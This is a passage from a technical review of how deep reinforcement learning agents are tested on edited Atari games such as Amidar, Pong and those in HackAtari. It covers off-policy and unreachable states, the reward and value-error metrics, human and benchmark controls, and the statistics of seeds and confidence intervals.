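Some edits need one change at the start of an episode, and others need a change at every step. In Lazy Enemy, a variant of Pong, the opponent stands still after returning the ball. The software tracks the ball and keeps resetting the opponent's position while the ball is moving towards the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that the collection had grown to more than 224 variants of over 33 games. They made most of the variants easier than the original, so that a lower score would point to a fault in the agent rather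 than a harder game.

### Changing one thing at a time

Suppose an Amidar agent takes over from a human player after 500 steps and soon dies. The gorilla is in an unusual place, the coloured segments form an unusual pattern, and the enemies are closer than the agent is used to. Any of these could be the cause, and more human starts won't separate them because they change together. With an editable simulator, the tester can take a state the agent handles and fill a few segments without moving the gorilla or the enemies. If the agent now fails, the filled segments caused the failure.

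Edits can also show that an agent depends on something irrelevant. Atrey and colleagues used Toybox to change only the score displayed on the Amidar screen, which doesn't affect where the gorilla should go. In separate tests, they reset the score to zero at intervals, replaced it with random numbers, froze it, or made it count down from 3,000. The agent's reward fell in every case, usually because the agent died early. Random numbers and resets lowered it more than a frozen score or a steady countdown did. The agent was trained with A2C, which learns a policy directly, so the result may not apply to Q-networks.

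Editing one variable can unintentionally change other things that matter to the agent. Atrey and colleagues call this a *fat-hand intervention*, a term borrowed from research on causation, and give moving the player as an example. Moving the gorilla changes its distance from every enemy and its route to the nearest uncoloured segment. If the agent then fails, the tester could repeat the test with the enemies removed. If the agent still stands idle, its new position is probably the cause, since there is no longer anything to avoid.

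CausalWorld builds single-factor testing into its design. For each variable $i$, such as a block's mass, Ahmed and colleagues define two sets of values that do not overlap, $A_i$ for training and $B_i$ for testing. To test the agent on variable $i$ alone, the tester draws that value from the test set and all the others from the training sets:

$$A_1 \times \dots \times A_{i-1} \times B_i \times A_{i+1} \times \dots \times A_n$$

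An agent may pass every single-factor test and still fail when two variables change together. Single-factor edits are therefore best for locating a weakness, while human starts or agent swaps are best for estimating how often an agent will fail when many variables differ at once.

### How this differs from an adversarial attack

Researchers have long known that tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a neural network give a wrong answer. In an *adversarial attack*, someone searches for the changes that do the most damage. Attacks on game-playing agents alter the pixels on their way to the network. *Training a Resilient Q-Network against Observational Interference* (2021) describes this kind of interference, which also includes random noise, with the formula

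$$x'_t = i_t\,\mathcal{I}(x_t) + (1 - i_t)\,x_t$$

Here $x_t$ is the true screen at step $t$, $\mathcal{I}(x_t)$ is the altered one, and $i_t$ is 1 when there is interference and 0 otherwise. The agent receives $x'_t$, but the game continues from its true state.

If an attacker repaints one segment on the agent's screen to look coloured, the simulator still has it as uncoloured, and the gorilla will earn a reward for covering it. The best move is unchanged, so a robust agent should ignore the repainting. If a tester instead edits the latent state, the segment really is coloured and covering it earns nothing. The best route may now be different, and a good agent should respond to the edit.

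The two kinds of test also differ in how the tester chooses the change. Witty and colleagues drew their edits at random within fixed limits, so the failure rates they report describe typical small changes. A successful attack shows that at least one harmful image exists, but that image may be extremely rare and may not depict any possible state of the game. A tester could also search adversarially for the most harmful latent edit, and the game could still continue from every state the search found.

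### New state or new task

An edit creates a new state if the old rules still apply to it. If the rules themselves change, the agent faces a new task, and the test is one of transfer learning. To tell the two apart, the tester can look for a state that exists in both versions of the game but leads to different results after the same action:

$$T_{\text{new}}(s,a,s') \neq T(s,a,s') \quad \text{for some } s \in S$$

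A moved gorilla passes this check because, although the board is unfamiliar, every action has the same effect as it would in the original game from the same position. A new movement rule for the enemies does not pass. Witty and colleagues built a version in which the enemies choose their path based on the track around them instead of following the timetable. An enemy may now turn left at a junction where it used to turn right, so what the agent learned about the enemy's route is no longer true. The Lazy Enemy variant of Pong is a new task for the same reason. In general, if the software has to keep overwriting a value to stop the game from restoring it, the tester has changed the rules.

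Removing an enemy is harder to classify. The original game never has four enemies, so the two versions have no states in common and the check finds no contradiction. Adding a segment gives the same result, since every board then has 89 segments instead of 88. In both cases the tester has extended the rules to cover new boards, which leaves open whether the extended game is still the same game.

One can argue that the number of enemies and the layout of the track are part of the game's rules, because they never change during play. Witty and colleagues' reason for separating the two kinds of test supports this view. They note that in their extrapolation tests, an agent can later return to states it knows from training and use what it learned there, which may not work if the rules have changed. But an agent that starts with four enemies will never return to a board with five.

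On the other hand, every object that remains behaves as it did before. Enemies still kill on contact and move on the same schedule, and uncoloured segments still earn a reward. An agent that had learned these facts would need no further training to play well with four enemies or one extra segment. This seems the better argument for judging whether an agent understands how Amidar works, and it supports Witty and colleagues' decision to count both edits as extrapolation. However, the argument would be weaker if the enemies' routes depended on the track, because an extra segment would then also send them along new paths.

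The answer also depends on which variables count as part of the state. In Toybox, the enemies' movement rule is a value in the exported text. If the tester counts that value as part of the state, changing the rule creates a new state. Testers should therefore fix the list of variables from step 1 before testing and publish it with the results. The Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes all the modes and difficulty levels built into Atari games as new environments, which avoids the issue in those cases.

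### When to call a state unreachable

A state created by editing the simulator may still be reachable through normal play. HackAtari can start Ms. Pac-Man in a different maze, but players normally get to later mazes by completing the first one. A skilled player could therefore reach the same state, apart from details such as the score, so it is off-policy. A CausalWorld state with a block in a new starting place is also off-policy if the robot could have pushed the block there itself. To call a state unreachable, the tester needs a reason why play cannot lead to it, like those in the table of Amidar edits.

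Those reasons also have limits. Tosch and colleagues concluded from watching Amidar that the enemies move in fixed loops. If so, they will all return to their starting positions at some point. By then, the gorilla could have coloured the segment next to its starting position and returned. A board with only that segment filled might therefore occur in play, at least if the score is not part of the state. Filling a segment on the far side of the maze instead avoids this problem.

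An unreachable state may also look almost the same as one the agent knows. One HackAtari variant moves the shields in Space Invaders by a single pixel, and the usual preprocessing, which shrinks the screen from 160 pixels wide to 84, reduces this to about half a pixel. In the original Amidar, the console draws only some of the characters in each frame, so an enemy is often missing from the screen even when all five are present. The label "unreachable" describes only the latent state, not what the agent sees. Testers should report the size of the edit with every result, because success after a one-pixel change is much weaker evidence of extrapolation than success after removing an enemy or putting the gorilla on the other side of the maze.

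## Scoring an agent and checking that the test state is fair

When an agent plays on from a test state, a tester can record how much reward it collects and how much that differs from what its network predicted. Witty and colleagues call these measures *total accumulated reward* (TAR) and *value estimate error* (VEE). The tester also needs a reference to compare the agent with, because neither measure shows whether a better player would have done well from the same state.

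### Total accumulated reward and value estimate error

For an agent that follows policy $\pi$ from state $s$ at time $t$:

$$\text{TAR}_\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} R_{t+k} \,\Big|\, S_t = s\Big]$$

$$\text{VEE}_\pi(s) = \hat v(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

TAR is the undiscounted sum of the rewards up to the end of the episode. VEE uses the discounted sum, $v_\pi(s)$, because that is the quantity the network learns to estimate. For a Q-network, $\hat v(s)$ is its highest action-value estimate. A positive VEE means that the network overestimated the state's value.

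Suppose the network of an Amidar agent values an edited board at 8.0. The agent earns a reward of 1 at steps 10, 20 and 40, then walks into an enemy. Its TAR is 3. With a discount of 0.99, the value it achieved is

$$0.99^{10} + 0.99^{20} + 0.99^{40} \approx 0.904 + 0.818 + 0.669 = 2.39$$

so its VEE is $8.0 - 2.39 = +5.61$. This follows Witty and colleagues' formula, which discounts a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$. The return that a DQN learns leaves the very next reward undiscounted, which changes the figures slightly, to 2.42 and +5.58. A tester should use the same convention as the training code.

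An agent that stands still until an enemy reaches it collects nothing. The table compares the first agent with three that have a TAR of 0.

| What happens | Network's estimate | TAR | Discounted value | VEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent colours three segments, then dies | 8.0 | 3 | 2.39 | +5.61 |
| It stands still and dies | 8.0 | 0 | 0 | +8.0 |
| It stands still and dies, and the network predicted this | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |
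| It starts beside an enemy that no player could escape | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | +0.2 |

TAR doesn't account for the difficulty of the state. It can rank two agents that start from the same state, since the best possible result is the same for both, but on its own a TAR of 0 could mean either bad play or a lost position. VEE doesn't detect bad play when the network correctly predicts the outcome, as in the third row. The last two rows have identical scores, although only one of the agents did anything wrong.

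An agent that stands still in a safe corner may never die, so the tester needs a time limit. TAR can depend heavily on this limit, but the discounted value barely does. With a limit of 500 steps, the rewards after the cutoff could add at most about 0.65 to the discounted value, even if the agent earned 1 at every later step.

### Mistakes in comparing and averaging the scores

Subtracting TAR from a network's value estimate mixes undiscounted and discounted rewards. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 1 every 25 steps for 1,000 steps. Its TAR is 40, but its discounted value is 3.5. A network that predicts 3.5 is correct, but the subtraction would suggest that it underestimates the state's value by 36.5.

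Mixing clipped and raw rewards can make an accurate value estimate look wrong. Witty and colleagues' agents received a clipped reward of 1 for any increase in the score, so their networks' estimates are in those units. If a move ten steps away raises the score by 50, it should add about 0.9 to the network's estimate after discounting. A tester who used the raw game score would expect it to add 45.

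Errors with opposite signs can also cancel. If a network overrates one board by 5 and underrates another by 5, its average VEE is 0. A tester should therefore report the average absolute error as well as the signed average, which shows whether the network tends to overrate boards.

In a game with random elements, the tester should average the returns from each state before calculating the absolute error of the network's value estimate. Suppose a state leads to a return of 0 or 10 with equal probability, and the network correctly estimates its value at 5. Each episode's return then differs from the estimate by 5, so averaging the absolute errors of individual episodes would make a perfect estimate look poor.

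Some negative correlation between TAR and VEE is also simple arithmetic, because VEE subtracts the achieved value. If the network gives every board the same estimate, VEE rises whenever the agent earns less. Witty and colleagues exaggerate this effect in their main chart by dividing the average VEE in each condition by the TAR in that condition. In the example above, this ratio is 1.9. If the agent had earned only its first reward, its VEE would rise by about a quarter, to 7.1, but the ratio would nearly quadruple, also to 7.1. The ratio is undefined for an agent that stands still.

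### When a low score means a hard state

Nobody knows the best policy's value in Amidar, but any other player provides a lower bound on it:

$$v^*(s) - v_\pi(s) \ \geq\ v_{\text{ref}}(s) - v_\pi(s)$$

If a reference player earns 20 more than the agent from the same state, the agent scores at least 20 below the best possible result. One good result from any reference player shows that the state is fair. If a reference player also does badly, the state may still be fair, because the reference may be a poor player.

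Witty and colleagues trained a separate benchmark agent on each of their five edits to the game. Four of these agents earned between 74 and 94 per cent of the normal reward, but the one trained with enemies removed earned only 14 per cent. That edit might have made the game harder, or the agent might have learned badly.

Results from the first HackAtari paper show how misleading a poor benchmark can be. Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on altered Atari games and asked at least three people per game to practise on the original and then play both versions. The table gives average scores.

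| Variation | PPO trained on the original | PPO trained on the variation | People, original game | People, variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, opponent stands still after returning the ball | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Boxing, only one arm can punch | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
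| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

People scored far more in the Kangaroo and Donkey Kong variations than in the original games, so the variations were possible even though the benchmark agents scored 0 in them. Delfosse and colleagues explain that the PPO agents never encountered a reward for reaching the end of the level, so they could not learn to do it. In One-armed Boxing, people did worse, but the benchmark agent showed that a high score was possible.

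Unlike a person, a benchmark agent shows whether the same kind of network can learn to handle the condition. But the agent may have memorised what to do, so its score is evidence about the difficulty of the test and not about generalisation.

If a test state comes from another agent's run, that agent can continue from it, and its performance serves as a reference. Relay evaluation uses the rate at which these original agents fail. This reference isn't available for an edited state, because no agent reached that state by playing.

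If an edit can only make the task easier, without lowering the best possible score, the agent's score in the normal game serves as the reference, and any drop is a shortfall. But a game that is easier to survive may also offer fewer points. In the original Amidar, removing an enemy removes the chance to catch it for 100 points, and each segment that the tester colours in advance removes one reward. With four of the 88 segments filled, this loss is too small to explain a large drop, but the lost points could matter more in other edits.

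### Human players as the control in HackAtari

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, a 2025 paper by Blüml and colleagues, tests both human players and agents on games with changes meant to make them easier. They took agents trained on 17 ordinary Atari games and tested them without further training on 32 variations, between one and four per game. Some variations change colours, and others remove hazards, stop moving objects or rearrange the level.

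Blüml and colleagues tested six algorithms that learn from pixels. DQN, C51, i-DQN and Munchausen DQN all learn action values, though C51 predicts a distribution of returns instead of an average. PPO and IMPALA learn a policy, and IMPALA collects experience from many copies of the agent in parallel. These agents had trained for 200 million frames with sticky actions, and most came from public collections. They also tested agents that receive a description or a simplified picture of the objects on the screen. One kind, SCoBots, chooses actions with decision trees.

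Their measure of *performance change* subtracts the score of an agent that acts at random, $R$, from the tested agent's score, $M$, in both versions of the game:

$$\text{PC} = \frac{(M_{\text{var}} - R_{\text{var}}) - (M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}})}{|M_{\text{orig}} - R_{\text{orig}}|}$$

A result of 0 means no change, and −100 per cent means that the agent did no better than random play. In Pong, for example, PPO's score fell from 18 to −15 when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. A random agent scores about −20.6 in both versions, so PPO's lead over it fell from 38.6 points to 5.6, a change of −85 per cent.

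For their user study, Blüml and colleagues recruited players online for 15 of the games, with one variation each. Each person was assigned a single game, practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for 15 minutes for a score, and then played the variation for 15 minutes. Participants received £7 and up to £3 more depending on their scores. An appendix says that 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text gives 128 in one place and 134 in another.

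Human scores rose on 13 of the 15 games, fell slightly in Bank Heist, and fell by about a third in Ms. Pac-Man. IMPALA was the most robust of the pixel-based agents, but its performance fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 games. The table shows nine of the games, with the original score first and the variation score second.

| Game | Change | People | DQN | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | Monkeys and coconuts removed | 460 → 2,431 | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 |
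| Frostbite | Ice floes lined up and still | 1,373 → 7,540 | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 |
| Seaquest | Enemies removed | 2,626 → 12,192 | 5,916 → 268 | 951 → 0 |
| Boxing | Player coloured red | −2.8 → −0.9 | 92 → −2 | 94 → −3 |
| Pong | Opponent stands still after returning the ball | −15.2 → −12.2 | 19 → −15 | 9 → 6 |
| Space Invaders | Shields moved by three pixels | 238 → 287 | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 |
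| Star Gunner | Mountains removed | 2,436 → 2,937 | 59,269 → 50,838 | 166,881 → 171,169 |
| Bank Heist | Two banks replaced by police cars | 269 → 242 | 1,064 → 0 | 388 → 0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | Different maze | 997 → 674 | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 |

The clearest cases are Kangaroo, Frostbite and Seaquest, where human scores show that plenty of points are available but the agents collect almost none. In Kangaroo, this may be partly because the agents had learned to earn points by fighting the monkeys, which are now gone. Blüml and colleagues note that the agents preferred fighting to rescuing the baby kangaroo.

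Object-based agents generally had smaller drops. Colour changes hardly affected them, and SCoBots lost less than 30 per cent on 9 of the 15 games, but most gameplay changes still caused large drops.

### What the human control can support

The human scores show that most of these variations are fair tests, but are weaker evidence that people adapt better than agents.

Everyone played the original first, so part of the improvement may come from practice. Tiredness could have had the opposite effect, and Blüml and colleagues suggest that it explains the drop in Ms. Pac-Man. A second group that played the original twice would have shown how much scores change without any edit to the game. The participants also had help that the agents did not. The Freeway information page shown in the paper explains the rules and then states, "All cars are stopped."

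People and agents also started from very different levels. In ordinary Pong, DQN scored 19 out of a maximum of 21, so it could gain only 2 points, while the average person scored −15 and could gain 36. In Space Invaders, DQN still scored more than the human players after its drop, which a measure of relative change doesn't show.

Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and because they expected that people wouldn't. The proportion of games in which an agent fails therefore doesn't estimate how often it would fail on a typical variation. One safeguard is to test every variation of a game. *Combining Pre-Trained Models for Enhanced Feature Representation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for Breakout, using all 25 variations that HackAtari offers.

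The random baseline also needs checking. In the Asterix variation, where the player becomes Obelix, a random agent's score rises from 219 to 2,063, so the items are probably worth much more. Subtracting the random score does not correct for this, and some of the 15-fold increase in human scores must come from the new scoring. In Bowling, IMPALA's raw score rose from 45 to 62 when only the top two pins were in play, but the random agent's rose from 63 to 90. The formula turns IMPALA's rise into a drop of 57 per cent, one of its 10 large drops. The random score of 63 in ordinary Bowling is suspicious because it is higher than the scores of five of the six trained agents, and an earlier published figure for random play is 23.

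Most of these tests also fall outside Witty and colleagues' definition of extrapolation. Stopping the cars in Freeway changes the rules, and recolouring the boxer changes how the game looks but not its latent state. Moving the shields in Space Invaders comes closest to creating an unreachable state. In that test, DQN lost nearly all its points, while IMPALA lost less than a third. HackAtari therefore provides strong evidence that agents depend on details of their training games, but it doesn't specifically measure how well they cope with unreachable states.

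### Follow-up work in 2026

Two papers from October 2026 repeat this kind of test. Neither is an independent replication, because some of the researchers also worked on HackAtari.

In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors and let users edit the rules directly. They trained PPO agents on 15 of these games, with three seeds, and tested them on altered versions. Performance fell in most cases, including on simplified versions, so the drops do not depend on the original emulator or on editing its memory. They report both the signed change in performance and its absolute size. Only the signed change shows that the agents got worse, because a large absolute change could also be an improvement.

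They also warn that some modifications change the goal, difficulty or best strategy so much that a comparison becomes ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to graphics, dynamics and rewards separately, and not grouping simplifications with harder variants.

The other paper found much smaller drops. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents with five seeds each and tested them on HackAtari variations of ten games. They measured *retained performance*, where $r_{\min}$ is the lowest return possible in the game:

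$$\varrho = \frac{r_{\text{var}} - r_{\min}}{r_{\text{orig}} - r_{\min}}$$

A PPO agent that learned from pixels lost 7 per cent. Two agents that received each object's position on the screen lost 30 and 62 per cent, but the same two designs lost 4 and 7 per cent when they received positions relative to the player. Information about objects therefore does not make an agent robust by itself, and the form of that information can matter more.

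The pixel-based agent did much better here than in the 2025 tests, and the set of variations and the way of averaging are more likely reasons than the choice of formula. The formula probably does not explain the difference, because either formula would give a loss of about 85 per cent for PPO's fall from 18 to −15 in Pong. The agent was not robust in general, since it lost 88 per cent of its performance when Derstroff and colleagues shifted the whole picture by trimming its empty border.

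### Interquartile means

Both HackAtari studies summarise their results with an *interquartile mean*, which leaves out the lowest and highest quarters and averages the rest. Atari researchers often use it because a few extremely high scores can dominate an ordinary mean.

For a test of generalisation, the discarded low scores may be the most important ones. Suppose an agent retains these shares of its normal performance on eight edits:

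$$0,\ 0,\ 0.95,\ 0.97,\ 1.00,\ 1.00,\ 1.02,\ 1.10$$

The agent failed completely on a quarter of the edits, and its ordinary mean is 0.76. Its interquartile mean is 0.98, which wrongly suggests that the edits barely affected it. The interquartile mean could hide failures in the same way in a study that pools many games. A tester should report the result for each edit and the share of states in which the agent scored close to zero before giving any overall average.

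### How many seeds

Two agents trained with the same algorithm can behave differently because they started with different random weights, explored differently or drew different batches from the replay buffer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists these and other sources of variation and calls a result from a single seed "an anecdote".

The number of seeds a tester needs depends on the claim. A customer checking whether a particular agent is safe to use needs many test states, but only that agent. To support a claim about an algorithm, such as "DQN does not extrapolate", a tester needs many separately trained agents, because thirty episodes played by one agent count as only one sample of the algorithm. Blüml and colleagues ran 30 episodes per setting, ten for each of three seeds. They describe the seeds in one place as belonging to separately trained agents and in another as evaluation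 seeds. If they used the same agent each time, their intervals leave out the variation between training runs.

If $n$ separately trained agents have scores with standard deviation $s$, the standard error of their mean is $s/\sqrt{n}$. Halving the uncertainty therefore takes four times as many agents. Researchers often prefer a *bootstrap* interval, which does not assume that scores follow a bell curve. The procedure has three steps:

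1. Draw $n$ scores at random from the $n$ results, allowing repeats, and compute their average.
2. Do this thousands of times.
3. Take the range that contains the middle 95 per cent of the averages.

When a study covers several games, *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends resampling the runs separately within each game. With this method, confidence intervals for the interquartile mean were good from about ten runs per game but too narrow with three. The method is less useful for a single game with few runs, as in a study of Amidar alone.

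*Position* (2024), a critique of benchmarking in reinforcement learning, concludes that far more seeds are needed, at least 100 for each algorithm in each environment, because it found that bootstrap intervals often missed the true value. It estimates that reliable intervals would take 20 to 50 times more computation. The two recommendations come from tests of different summary measures, so they don't directly contradict each other, but both imply that three seeds are too few for a trustworthy interval. Results from five seeds can also be misleading. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) compares two algorithms with five seeds each and finds a significant difference ($p = 0.031$), but warns that the real chance of error may be higher because the test's assumptions may not hold.

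Large differences take fewer seeds to detect than small ones. A tester can also reduce noise by running each agent from both the edited and the unedited start, then averaging the per-agent differences. This removes the variation that comes from some agents being better players overall. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) uses a related design, comparing methods across 50 shared training seeds.

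In the same paper, the return of a typical DQN agent still varied from one saved copy to the next near the end of training, with a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points depending on the version and the task. Depending on when the tester stops training, the saved copy may therefore be unusually good or bad. The tester should choose the copy by a rule fixed in advance, or test several.

Some results are simple counts, such as how many agents stood still until they died. For these, the paper uses a *Wilson interval*, which works even when every agent behaves in the same way. If all $n$ agents fail, the lower end of the 95 per cent interval is

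$$\frac{n}{n + 1.96^2}$$

The lower bound on the failure rate is 92.9 per cent when 50 out of 50 agents fail, but only 44 per cent when three out of three fail. After three failures, it is therefore still possible that more than half of newly trained agents would succeed.

Testing many edits also produces false positives. Six algorithms and 32 variations allow up to 192 comparisons, and at the usual 5 per cent threshold, nine or ten of them would look significant even if no edit had any effect. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons, which here gives about 0.00026. The correction matters little for a drop from 9,669 points to 19, but a small drop on one edit out of many may be due to chance.

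## What the tests found in Q-networks playing Amidar

Witty and colleagues applied these tests to Q-networks trained on Amidar and found that small changes to the game often made a successful agent fail. The agents, the workshop paper and the longer preprint describing them all date from 2018. Witty and colleagues published a journal version in November 2021, with Kaleigh Clary as an additional author. Its abstract has one new sentence, about their focus on DQNs, and the same conclusions as the preprint.

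### The agent and its normal game

The main agent in the preprint, called the baseline, was a DQN with three later improvements:

- A *dueling network* estimates how good a state is separately from how much better or worse each action is than the others, then combines the two. It can learn that a position is bad without trying every action there.
- Double Q-learning reduces the network's tendency to overestimate values.
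- *Prioritised replay* draws a stored transition more often if the network's estimate for it was badly wrong.

Witty and colleagues trained their agent with OpenAI's published code and the training settings of Mnih and colleagues. The agent's reward stopped rising after about 50 million training actions. All five of its actions were movements, so it apparently could not press the button that lets the gorilla pass through enemies.

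In the control condition, the agent played from the normal start with nothing changed. Its value errors were small and about as often positive as negative, so the network predicted its usual game well. Witty and colleagues expressed the reward in every other condition as a share of the control reward. If the agent always took its highest-rated action, the control was a single game repeated, and every comparison depends on the reward from that one game.

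### How they made the off-policy states

Witty and colleagues interrupted play at nine points, after 100, 200 and so on up to 900 steps. They used three sources of off-policy states:

- *Random actions.* The tested agent took 10 or 20 of them before resuming normal play.
- *Human starts.* Four people played 30 games each. Witty and colleagues picked 75 action sequences at random from those longer than 1,000 steps and took the state at each of the nine points, which gives 675 states.
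- *Agent swaps.* Five trained agents supplied states for the others. They were the baseline, an agent that began its training episodes with 50 random actions, and three agents with smaller networks. When one of the five was under test, the states came from the other four.

The human starts, unlike the random actions, include a partial check that the states were fair. Every human sequence lasted more than 1,000 steps and the agent took over at step 900 at the latest, so the human player always survived at least 100 steps past the handover.

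The agent swaps provide much less variety. If the four other agents always took their highest-rated actions, each would play one fixed game, so taking nine points from each game would give only 36 states. Witty and colleagues chose these agents because they believed the policies would differ enough, but they don't report how much the games overlapped.

The unreachable states came from the five edits described earlier: removing enemies, shifting an enemy, adding a segment, filling segments and moving the player.

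### Rewards from the altered states

In the preprint's opening example, filling one segment cut the agent's reward to about a tenth. The example compares only two runs, but the wider experiments show that the result was not a fluke.

The agent did worst in tests that filled segments or moved the player. It mostly stood still in these tests and often died without colouring any segments. Even a weak player would colour some of the track near the start, since the enemies take time to arrive, so this failure is more basic than a loss of skill.

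Witty and colleagues present most of their results as bar charts and give few numbers in the text, so the size of the drop in each condition is hard to state exactly. They also plot individual games, showing the value the network predicted at each step and the value the agent then achieved. Games from unreachable states were consistently shorter than the others and had a larger gap between predicted and achieved value.

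The difference in length partly results from the test design. The plots of off-policy games include the steps before the agent takes over, so a game handed over at step 900 lasts at least 900 steps even if the agent dies immediately. Games with an edited start include no such steps. The larger gap between predicted and achieved value is therefore better evidence than game length that unreachable states were harder for the agent.

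Comparing rewards has the opposite bias. A game that has run for 900 steps usually has fewer segments left to colour than a new one. If the control reward covers a whole game, an agent that takes over late will score below it even if it plays well. Edited games start from the beginning and have at most four fewer segments to colour, so this bias cannot explain the very low rewards when segments were filled or the player was moved.

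### Overestimated values

The network overestimated the value of the state in every off-policy and unreachable condition. The error in its estimates also rose as reward fell, and Witty and colleagues describe the two as very strongly anticorrelated. They conclude that the agent's ability to choose good actions is related to its ability to judge how good a state is.

Part of this correlation arises because value estimate error is the estimated value minus the achieved value. The direction of the errors is more informative, but it also needs careful interpretation. An agent that stands still until it dies achieves a value of 0, so any positive estimate is an overestimate. In states where the agent failed completely, overestimation therefore means that the network did not predict the failure.

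The control errors were balanced around 0 and the network overestimated only once the game had changed, so the overestimates don't come from a general tendency to predict too much. In Lan and colleagues' simulated robots, by contrast, the critic gave lower values to unfamiliar states. Those lower values could give an operator some warning, but the Amidar network's optimistic estimates would give little.

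### Changes to the training

Witty and colleagues tried to produce more general agents with three ideas from supervised learning: more data, more varied data and a smaller model.

| Change | What they did | Effect in altered states |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of training | Saved copies after 10, 20, 30 and 40 million actions | Shorter training gave slightly more reward |
| Smaller final layers | Halved the fully connected layers to 256 units | The largest gain from a smaller network |
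| Fewer layers | Removed the last of three convolutional layers | Some gain, mainly when enemies were changed |
| Narrower layers | Halved the channels in each convolutional layer | No specific gain mentioned |
| Random openings | Began every training episode with 30 or 50 random actions | The largest gain overall |

Longer training raised the agent's reward in the normal game but slightly lowered it in the altered ones. This pattern would be expected if the agent were fitting itself more closely to its usual route. However, Witty and colleagues call the difference minimal, and a Q-network's performance can vary between saved copies for no systematic reason. The result is therefore weak evidence that long training harms generalisation, though it is stronger evidence that tens of millions of extra actions did not help.

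The agent trained with 50 random opening actions collected nearly twice as much reward as the baseline agent from human starts and in all five unreachable conditions. When an enemy was shifted, it earned almost as much as the agent trained specifically for that edit, which earned 74 per cent of the baseline reward. A rough calculation from these figures puts the baseline agent near 40 per cent in that condition.

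Some of the gain on human starts may be due to memory, because random openings lead the agent through more of the states that people also reach. Memory explains the gain on the edited games less well, because no opening produces a board with distant segments already filled or an enemy missing, so the agent had to respond to boards it had never seen. Random openings therefore seem to have improved extrapolation, as more varied replay data did in the study of 40 starting states.

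The agent did better than the baseline in every condition, and if that includes the control, it may simply have been a better player. Reporting each agent's reward in the altered conditions as a share of its own control reward would show how much of the gain was specific to unfamiliar states. The doubling is also less impressive because the reward was very low to begin with, and an agent that rises from, for example, 5 to 10 per cent of its normal reward would still play badly.

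In his lecture slides *Assessing the Robustness of Deep RL Algorithms*, Littman describes the results more cautiously than in the preprint he co-wrote. He says that more varied experience helps "a bit" and that the results for smaller networks are mixed. This reading seems fairer, because the results come from single agents and the gains started from a low level.

### How fair the edited games were

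The table gives the rewards of the benchmark agents, each trained on one of the edits. The last column shows the largest drop that could be due to the edit making the game harder. Any larger drop must come from the baseline agent.

| Edit | Benchmark reward, as a share of the baseline reward | Drop that difficulty could explain |
|---|---|---|
| Segment added | 94% | Up to 6 points |
| Player moved | 90% | Up to 10 points |
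| Segments filled | 77% | Up to 23 points |
| Enemy shifted | 74% | Up to 26 points |
| Enemies removed | 14% | Up to 86 points |

The benchmarks are most convincing for the two edits where the baseline agent did worst. That agent often earned nothing, but another agent with the same kind of network earned 90 per cent of the baseline reward when the player was moved and 77 per cent when segments were filled. The edited games were therefore still playable, and a network of this kind could learn to handle them.

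Removing enemies is unlikely to have made the game harder, because enemies kill the gorilla and the remaining ones follow the same timetable as before. The agent has fewer chances to catch enemies, but this reduces its reward only slightly, because the reward was limited to 1 for each rise in the score. The benchmark for removed enemies is too weak to confirm this by itself. On that evidence alone, even a drop of 80 per cent might mean that the game had become harder.

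It is much more likely that this benchmark agent learned badly. Witty and colleagues do not explain the result. Training a few more agents on the same edit would have shown whether it was bad luck. Without a better benchmark, the most sensible comparison is with the baseline agent's own normal reward.

The shifted enemy raises a different problem, because it follows a timetable and may have gone straight back to its scheduled place. Witty and colleagues describe shifting the enemy some steps along its path. This suggests they changed its place in the timetable, but anyone repeating the test should check that the shift lasts.

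### Few agents

The preprint describes one agent for each training setting and mentions no repeats with other random seeds. The four copies saved during training come from the same run as the baseline. The study is therefore strong evidence that these agents were brittle, but much weaker evidence about how often newly trained Q-networks would be brittle, or about which training method is best.

In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) show how much a small sample can miss. They trained ten agents with each of three algorithms on five Atari games, then recorded 100 games by each agent. They did not test Amidar, and they left out DQN because it took too long to train. With PPO on Breakout, the average score was 209 with a standard error of only 3.2, yet individual scores covered nearly the whole range possible on the first level. With A2C on Q\*bert, the scores formed two clusters,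 and hardly any games scored near the average of 2,425, which fell between them.

An average reward in the Amidar study could mislead in the same way. If an agent averages 30 per cent of its normal reward after random edits, it may earn about 30 per cent each time, or it may stand still in seven games out of ten and play normally in the other three. The second case would be a more specific fault and perhaps easier to fix. Clary and colleagues recommend publishing the full distribution of scores, which takes far less computing than training new agents.

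They also warn that choosing the best of several agents by average score tends to favour lucky ones. The agent with 50 random openings stood out among several variants, so some of its lead may be luck. It led in every condition, but this is limited evidence against luck because all the conditions tested the same agent.

For Amidar, training more agents matters more than replaying the same ones. Tosch and colleagues evaluated 30 trained agents and found very little variation between games by the same agent, as expected in a deterministic game.

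### Other agents in Amidar and Q-networks in another game

Tosch and colleagues also tested whether an A2C agent had learned to avoid Amidar's enemies in general or only on their usual paths. They trained it with enemies that follow the timetable, then tested it under three other movement rules, in which enemies followed a simple rule thought to govern the original game, turned at random at each junction, or chased the player on sight. These are tests of transfer because they change the game's rules.

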